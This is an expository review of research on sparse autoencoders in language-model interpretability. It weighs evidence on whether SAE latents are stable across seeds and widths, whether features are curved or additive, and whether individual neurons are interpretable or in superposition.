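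SAE researchers can't directly measure what they want. Researchers in the other fields mostly could, for example by checking whether a search returned the right kind of image or an optimizer reached a lower loss, although FID is a proxy too and disentanglement researchers never agreed on one definition. When researchers can measure their goal directly, equal tuning and enough seeds can show whether a new method is better. The same procedure would show which SAE design has the best reconstruction or the least absorption, but not whether its latents match the features of the language model.

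Artificial activations give sparse autoencoders known features to recover, much as images with known factors did for disentanglement methods. But settings that worked on one image dataset did not reliably work on another, so the design that performs best on artificial activations may not be the best one for a language model.

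## Do different autoencoders find the same features?

Researchers can test an SAE without a list of the language model's true features by retraining it after changing the random seed, width or training data, and checking which latents reappear. If training finds the network's own features, most latents should reappear.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of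 up to 46 degrees, but unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually much further apart.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model to test whether each seed simply picks up a different sample of the network's features. This might happen if the network has far more features than the SAE has latents, and a latent missing from one SAE should then turn up in others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, but about 35% were. Some latents evidently come back almost every time, while a large group hardly ever does.

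The latents that didn't reappear in the other SAE were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had nothing like it. Any single SAE therefore misses some features that a person would recognize.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

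### Which latents come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were "stable" (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 10% were "unstable" (reappearing in at most 5%). The SAEs look more consistent here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, but the matching rule was looser because it ignored the encoder, and the network and width were also different.

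Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some stable latents from the reconstruction harmed both its accuracy and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

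The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. This can happen in a plane, for example, where three latents 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point with at most two active at once. The same three latents rotated by 60 degrees can do this too. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, both sets work equally well, and training may find either. Each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the other set, so two SAEs can represent the same plane with no matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this kind of instability in artificial data by confining 20 of 100 features to a plane. They don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real network.

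They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable across seeds, although many still scored highly on automated interpretation. Agreement between seeds is therefore one of the few label-free measures that clearly separates a trained network from a random one.

Researchers may be able to predict which latents are stable without training many SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Directions in crowded regions came back more often across seeds, although the team had expected isolated directions to be the most stable because every seed would be forced to find them.

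### Training time and design

More training makes SAEs agree more, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs scored well on SAEBench after very little data, but few of their latents matched those of the fully trained version. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B shared only 2% of its latents with the fully trained version after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, compared with the full 500 million. Two SAEs can therefore get similar benchmark scores with largely different dictionaries.

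The design matters as well. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The original ReLU design reconstructs worst but is by far the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose also found that features overlap more between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

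Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, got the opposite ranking. Of the seven designs they compared on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent. Matched decoder directions in the TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, whereas two random dictionaries of that size would average about 0.15. The team had picked the settings that made each design most consistent, and its ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. It is unclear whether these two factors explain the whole disagreement.

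The gap between a score of 0.80 and 42% is also smaller than it looks. If half the latents matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the 0.7 threshold.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model actually uses. Song and colleagues reply that even then, the division is more useful if its parts are stable. Otherwise researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch, and an explanation built on one SAE's latents may be impossible to reproduce with another. They want papers to report consistency routinely, preferably alongside how often the latents are active. In their TopK SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

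### When is there only one right dictionary?

Disagreement between seeds can have two causes. The loss may have several equally good solutions, or it may have one that training fails to reach. Mathematicians have worked out when sparse dictionary learning has a single solution, apart from the order and scale of the directions. In plain words, a theorem that Song and colleagues use requires that:

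- every activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions;
- no activation can be written as such a sum in two different ways;
- the data contain enough different combinations of features.

The second condition fails easily. Suppose K is 2 and the dictionary has latents pointing right, diagonally up to the right, and diagonally down to the right. The activation (1.41, 0) could then be "right" at strength 1.41 or both diagonals at strength 1, and we can't determine which from the activation alone. The third condition fails if two features always occur together, because we can't distinguish them from a single feature with any amount of data.

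Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. Their reconstructions are imperfect, and for 16,384 latents and K = 32, the theorem's guarantee requires about 10²⁰⁰ suitably chosen activations. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a small artificial test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, the guarantee requires 940,800 activations, but TopK SAEs learned nearly the right directions from 50,000, with an average similarity of 0.97.

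That SAE had as many latents as there were features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features, its best latents still matched the true directions at 0.95, but two seeds matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents had no definite feature to learn, so they differed between seeds. SAEs trained from different seeds can therefore differ even when each has found nearly every feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match was poor both with the true directions (0.75) and between seeds (0.60).

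Even SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different latents on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while using different latents. They then compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. After matching, the SAEs' decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But only 40% of the latents active on a token in either SAE were active in both, so two people using these SAEs to explain the same token would start from different lists of latents.

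Letting latents take negative values raised this overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder made the SAEs almost perfectly consistent on artificial data. On Pythia it gave the best reconstruction, but the overlap was only 38%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on Pythia fails to reach the best solution. The problem extends beyond SAEs. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a whole class of concept-finding methods together and shows that, without further assumptions, different sets of concepts can account for the same activations equally well.

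### Stitching autoencoders together

Changing the width raises a different problem, because a wider SAE is supposed to learn something new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one:

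1. For each latent in the wide SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrow SAE.
2. If the similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel and added it to the narrow SAE. On average this reduced the reconstruction error, so the narrow SAE had been missing something.
3. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent would represent the same thing twice and usually made the error worse. They therefore swapped it in and took out the narrow SAE's similar latents.

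For GPT-2 Small, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with those in a 768-latent SAE. One of these novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. By repeating these steps, the team turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288, and the error fell on average at each stage.

It was unsurprising that 768 latents were incomplete, but more troubling that some latents in the wide SAE each resembled several latents in the narrow one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A wider SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The wider SAE is sparser, but its "blue square" latent combines features that the network represents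 separately.

To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE had 2,304, using about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". Shown only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

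This is good evidence that the directions in a wide SAE share common parts, but weaker evidence that the network has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving out much of what distinguishes them. A network could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction partly aligns with the one for scientists. The SAEs can't show which description is right, because one width yields "Einstein" and another yields the parts. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the width that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

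### The case for stable features

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The paper assumes that a model's representations are exact sparse sums of a fixed set of feature directions, with at most K active at once. It proves that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary describes the representations as compactly. Any exact alternative with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

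Real SAEs are probably much too narrow to hold every feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that, with a suitable K, such an SAE should still learn individual features rather than blends, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle and compare the SAE to a person with a limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for the pair would be handy, but then describing a tree on its own would take an awkward phrase. Separate words are more useful once trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

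The theorem guarantees that an SAE with m latents learns feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of m, so an SAE 32 times as wide is sure to learn fewer than six times as many. The SAEs recovered many more than this in simulations.

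The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a narrow SAE should have matches in every wider one. SAEs trained on different data should share the latents for features that are common in both. And when a general latent splits into specific ones as the SAE gets wider, the general latent should eventually return.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the first model and 69% for the second had a match in all five wider SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Principal components, the baseline, typically matched about 1% of the time and never more than 15%.

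For the third prediction, they looked at hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Recovery was best at every level in the two widest SAEs. In one case, a latent for words starting with "a" developed gaps and then recovered. The last three columns show how often it was active on words with each beginning:

| Width | K | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
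| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, K changed along with the width. When the team gave the narrower SAEs the same K as the widest, the dip disappeared. So the general latent's return may have been due more to allowing more active latents than to a larger dictionary, as the team acknowledges.

Embedding models are also a limited test, because they turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, while most SAE research is about the activations inside models that predict the next token. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest the residual stream as a natural next step.

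### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The overlap figures are easier to reconcile than they look because, under the recovery principle, a narrow SAE's latents should reappear in a wide one, but the reverse need not hold. If 70% of 4,096 latents persist, they account for only about 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. The rest could depend heavily on the seed, as latents did in Llama's wide SAEs. Both sides also find that frequently active latents are the most likely to recur. Sceptics can therefore point out that most of a wide dictionary may be arbitrary, though defenders can reply that the shared part is not. Either way, a researcher can't treat one SAE's dictionary as the definitive list of features.

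Leask and colleagues found that the latents of wide SAEs combine those of narrow ones, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe the latents of narrow SAEs as blends that wide SAEs separate. The number of active latents may explain the disagreement. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, this number (L0) stayed at about 43 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 latents to 98,304, so training the widest SAE strongly favored merging concepts such as "blue" and "square" into one latent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the number (K) rise to 128. Training a meta-SAE on Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's widest dictionary would test this explanation directly, but they don't report doing so.

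Some findings fit this explanation badly. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK SAEs trained with different seeds agree less as K rises, whereas they should agree more if too small a K were the main obstacle to finding the features. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable at K = 64 and 56% at K = 128. At K = 256, half the number of dimensions, only 3% were stable, though most of the latents in that SAE were hardly ever active. Song and colleagues report instead that agreement is highest at an intermediate K.

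But SAEs trained from different seeds can also learn the same wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, when K was too small, a dictionary of mixed features had a lower error than the correct one, so training favored the mixture whatever the seed. Principal component analysis also gives the same components every time, yet few people would consider them a network's features. Agreement between SAEs trained on different data is therefore more informative than agreement between seeds, since a mixture that lowers error on one collection of text may not do so on another.

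*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends presenting SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition and using interventions to check whether they affect the model as their labels suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues' removal test is a step toward such checks because it shows that stable latents carry information the model needs. But a latent can affect the model without matching one of the model's own features. The "short" latent that had absorbed "starts with S" had a large effect on Gemma's spelling, and such latents could well be stable, since absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed.

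## Do networks represent features the way the method assumes?

SAEs that agree with one another could still be wrong about what a network contains, because they all share the same assumptions about it. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed feature directions, and that there are more of these directions than dimensions. Both assumptions are about the network, so researchers can test them without deciding which SAE is best.

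### Days on a circle

The best-known exception to the assumption that each feature has a fixed direction dates from May 2024. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

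Engels and colleagues called a two-dimensional feature irreducible only if it can't be described as two one-dimensional features that either vary independently or never occur together. If one coordinate stands for size and the other for brightness, and they vary independently, the plane holds two ordinary features. The same is true if the two never occur together, so that every point lies on one axis or the other. A circle fits neither description, because most points need both coordinates and each coordinate restricts the other.

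A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around, such as counting days of the week. Each day is a turn of 51.4 degrees, so "two days from Monday" is a turn of 103 degrees and a week is a full turn. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B such problems. When they moved an activation to a different place on the circle, the answer tended to change accordingly, which is evidence that the models use the circle to compute the answer.

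In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the view that seven points on a circle are seven separate features that happen to be neatly arranged. They fed Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, and plotted the activations along their principal components. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together. They then moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's output probabilities shifted smoothly. The steering is better evidence than the plots, since principal components tend to show curves for almost any data that varies smoothly.

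Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict definition. Their proposed replacement for the first assumption is fairly conservative:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

Here each p is a point on the manifold of one concept, and only a few concepts are present at once. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the sparse sum that SAEs assume. The proposal keeps addition and sparsity and drops only the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction.

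### Covering a curve with latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations that lie on a curve if it has enough straight directions to cover it. On a circle of radius 1, four latents that point right, up, left and down can rebuild any point, usually with two active. Another SAE could assign a latent to each stretch of the circle and activate only the nearest one. Its squared error at any point is the squared sine of the angle between the point and that latent's direction.

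| Latents | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, along the axes | 2 | 0 |
| 7, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.064 |
| 36, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.003 |

With an L0 penalty of λ for each active latent, the total loss is 2λ for the first dictionary and λ + 0.003 for the last. Any λ above 0.003 therefore favours the 36 latents, if the dictionary has room for them. Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture" and the 36-latent solution "tiling".

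Comparing the latents' directions still reveals the geometry after tiling. In the seven-latent dictionary, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have one of −0.90, so the directions still reflect the order of the week. But a researcher who reads latents one at a time will see seven seemingly unrelated detectors. Tiling also interferes with steering, because adding the "Wednesday" direction to a "Monday" activation gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is 25% too long.

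Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent manifolds, using artificial activations made from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and SAEs with 512 latents. They measured how well a small, fixed group of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction was best with about four latents active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, redundant latents activated for every point and each became less specific. They call this last state "dilution" and place SAEs trained on real language models roughly in it, because those SAEs split some parts of a manifold too finely and covered other parts several times over.

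They also proved that an SAE with low enough error will capture a manifold compactly if its dictionary contains directions that span the manifold's subspace and no two of its directions are too similar. For a curve in a plane, the largest similarity allowed is one third. A dictionary that has already tiled a circle exceeds this limit, as does one with much feature splitting. The proof also assumes an ideal search for the active latents, which a trained encoder only approximates.

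Researchers may be able to regroup the latents that represent a manifold afterwards. Latents that tile a manifold rarely activate together, while latents that capture it usually do. Bhalla and colleagues therefore took data on which latents were active together and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics in which pairs of units can favour matching or opposite states. On the artificial data, this recovered the right groups without labels. Grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, can miss members of the same manifold, such as days on opposite sides of the week. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping unreliable on real SAEs, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

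They argue that curved features explain several of the bad results for SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds could split the same curve in different places, steering with one latent could push an activation off the curve, and a description of one piece could miss what the whole curve represents. This is plausible for some latents, but it can't be the full explanation, because SAEs also absorbed and mixed features on artificial data that contained no curves.

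### The geometry each encoder assumes

An SAE's activation function also builds in an assumption about what features look like. Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues worked this out in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) by identifying the region of activation space where each latent can be active.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it switches on or off at most once along any straight line. It can't be active for a medium amount of something but inactive for both smaller and larger amounts. The same is true of latents in Gated SAEs with shared weights and in BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold.

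Ignoring biases, doubling an activation in a TopK SAE doubles every latent without changing which ones are largest, so which latents are selected depends only on the activation's direction. TopK also gives a simple concept and a complicated one the same number of latents, which fits badly if the simple concept occupies one dimension and the complicated one occupies five.

Hindupur and colleagues built artificial data in which concepts differed in dimension or couldn't be separated by a flat boundary, and existing designs failed when the data violated their assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, handled both cases by activating latents according to how close the activation is to a learned point. SpaDE still assumes that closeness is the right criterion, but the results give a reason to doubt that any single encoder suits every feature in a network. None of the 2024 papers on variants had chosen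 its activation function by first measuring the shape of the features.

### Directions that don't scale or add

Features can be curved and still add together. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption that features add, along with the idea that moving further in a direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one steering vector that makes a language model do a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. He also learned two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third one.

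A single SAE latent along the first vector would have four meanings, depending on how strongly it activated. No ReLU or JumpReLU latent could isolate the second or third task, because it would have to switch on and then off again as its input moved along a line.

Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, and in a space with thousands of dimensions an optimizer can probably find directions that ordinary text never produces. He expected this objection, and sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural, since vectors learned by gradient descent steer better. That is a good reply about steering, but it is less convincing about the first assumption, which describes the activations a network produces when it reads text. Hewitt cites a more natural case from 2024, in which small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence learned to store position in nested layers, like those of an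 onion, but these networks are quite unlike language models.

He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. His experiments therefore count only against the strong version of the assumption, that every feature is a direction, but SAEs rely on something close to that version.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Two studies from 2024 suggest that an SAE's error comes only partly from its dictionary being too small. That part of the error would consist of features the SAE hasn't learned. Those features would be directions like any others, so a wider SAE would learn them.

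Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 activations either with an SAE's reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions typically changed the model's predictions two to four times as much as the random vectors did, so SAE errors aren't harmless noise.

Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark then studied what the errors consist of in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used linear regression to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. This predicted about half of the error vector, as one would expect if much of it came from missing features. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse, but it still accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions. Larger SAEs also mostly had trouble reconstructing the same texts as smaller ones. Using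 a stronger search to choose the active latents barely reduced the unpredicted half, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause.

This doesn't prove that the leftovers are curves. Gao and colleagues had suspected that activations contain a part with little structure, which would look much the same. A small prediction error also doesn't mean that the SAE misses little. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

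### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

The second assumption, superposition, is the reason for replacing neurons with a dictionary. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that mixed neurons and superposition are separate claims. Toy models had shown only that superposition can happen, and before 2025 the evidence for it in real networks came mostly from neurons that seemed to mix unrelated features.

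More direct evidence came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), in which Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on small sets of neurons in seven language models. They found that early layers represented some features only through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while some features in middle layers seemed to have their own neurons.

Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence, now thinks it was misinterpreted. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars does so because both contain a V shape.

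He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural elements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been interpretable, but he found that 99% to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If networks combine unrelated features in single neurons when they have too few, the smallest versions should do this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

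Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings that build on old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so he treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". In early audits, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. By comparison, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

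The weak point is the judgment of which concepts are related. To someone who knows only the end points, "iy" and "do it yourself" look like a textbook case of polysemanticity. Cammarata can watch the link form during training, which is real evidence, but an ingenious person can find a connection between many pairs of concepts. A useful control would combine the activating examples of randomly chosen neurons and measure how often the same investigators attribute the combined examples to a single job. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how loosely one defines "related", and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

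### How well can people describe a neuron?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts.

The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at once. On every token, the team kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. The team then traced how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into groups they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

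For the description tests, AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a short account of it, and another model had to use that account:

| Test | What the description had to support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling a passage that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predicting strong activations token by token, to stand in for the switched-off neuron | 73% of the recoverable damage repaired |
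| Input synthesis | Writing text that activates the neuron | Stronger than anything in 10 billion tokens |

Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests, because a vague description would not repair the model's predictions. Detection against random text is easier, because a judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado could reject almost any random passage, even if the neuron responds to the whole American West. All three also concentrate on strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found the clearest meanings and most of the influence on the model.

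Bushnaq's objection to how SAE papers report loss also applies to the 2.9% rise from zeroing weak neurons. If loss falls with about the 0.05 power of training compute, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, that rise is like training the model with only 56% of the compute. The GPT-4 SAE did much more damage at a single layer, but the comparison is loose because an SAE on the residual stream has to rebuild all of it, while zeroing weak neurons leaves the rest of the stream alone.

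Sparsity isn't in itself evidence against superposition, either, because a neuron that responded to five rare, unrelated things would be inactive on nearly every token. The analysis of modes does bear on the second assumption, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact. A model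 might therefore store more facts than it has neurons by representing each fact with a combination of meaningful neurons.

### Critics and a test on 23 models

The best-known criticisms came before most of this evidence. MIT Technology Review collected reactions to Cammarata's essay in October 2026, three weeks before the companion paper, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

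Potts's complaint has less force now that there are experiments on a modern language model. Hilton's complaint is about a different question, because even if every neuron had a clear meaning, people might still not understand what hundreds of thousands of them do together. Cammarata concedes much of this and says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

In late November, a team posting as inneratom-ai checked how far the sparsity result extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

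| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% reported for Qwen3.6. Part of the difference comes from how the neurons were counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

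The router also affects how selective neurons look. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The team hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6.

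These results limit the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't show that neurons are in superposition. They do explain why someone might still want an SAE. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, and nobody can read 4,600 descriptions for each token. An SAE gives a list of perhaps 100, but that list may be less faithful to the model.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

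In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near full capacity, but not among its MLP neurons.

Part of the case is that the residual stream has too few dimensions for every neuron to write in its own perpendicular direction. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions. The neurons themselves don't have this constraint. Linsefors also argues, from work on toy models, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. As further evidence, Linsefors cites results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into components.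 VPD found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic still held the more traditional view in August 2026. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from polysemantic neurons. But much of their concern is with the residual stream, and it would remain even if each neuron represented only one feature. Because so many components read from and write to a small space, unrelated components can appear strongly connected. Reading the weights directly reveals many connections that the model never uses or that even harm it.

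The stability results from SAEs give this middle position some support. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, about 8,500 latent directions reappeared under nearly every seed, but the residual stream of even the largest GPT-2 has only 1,600 dimensions. Some of those directions could be combinations of other features or pieces of a curve, so 8,500 is not a count of features. Still, so many reproducible directions would be odd if the stream held no more features than dimensions.

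If Linsefors is right, the neuron results weaken the case for SAEs trained on MLP neurons, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, much more than the case for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Residual-stream SAEs include those for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and many of those in Gemma Scope.

### When researchers tested the two assumptions

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Toy networks with known features | Superposition is possible |
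| May 2023 | Probes on small sets of neurons | Signs of superposition in early layers |
| March and October 2024 | Analysis of SAE errors | Unusually harmful, and only half explained by a linear prediction |
| May 2024 | Search for multidimensional features | Circles for days and months, which models use |
| April 2026 | Curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs break them into pieces |
| October and November 2026 | Audits of neurons in modern language models | Most strong activations have a describable role |
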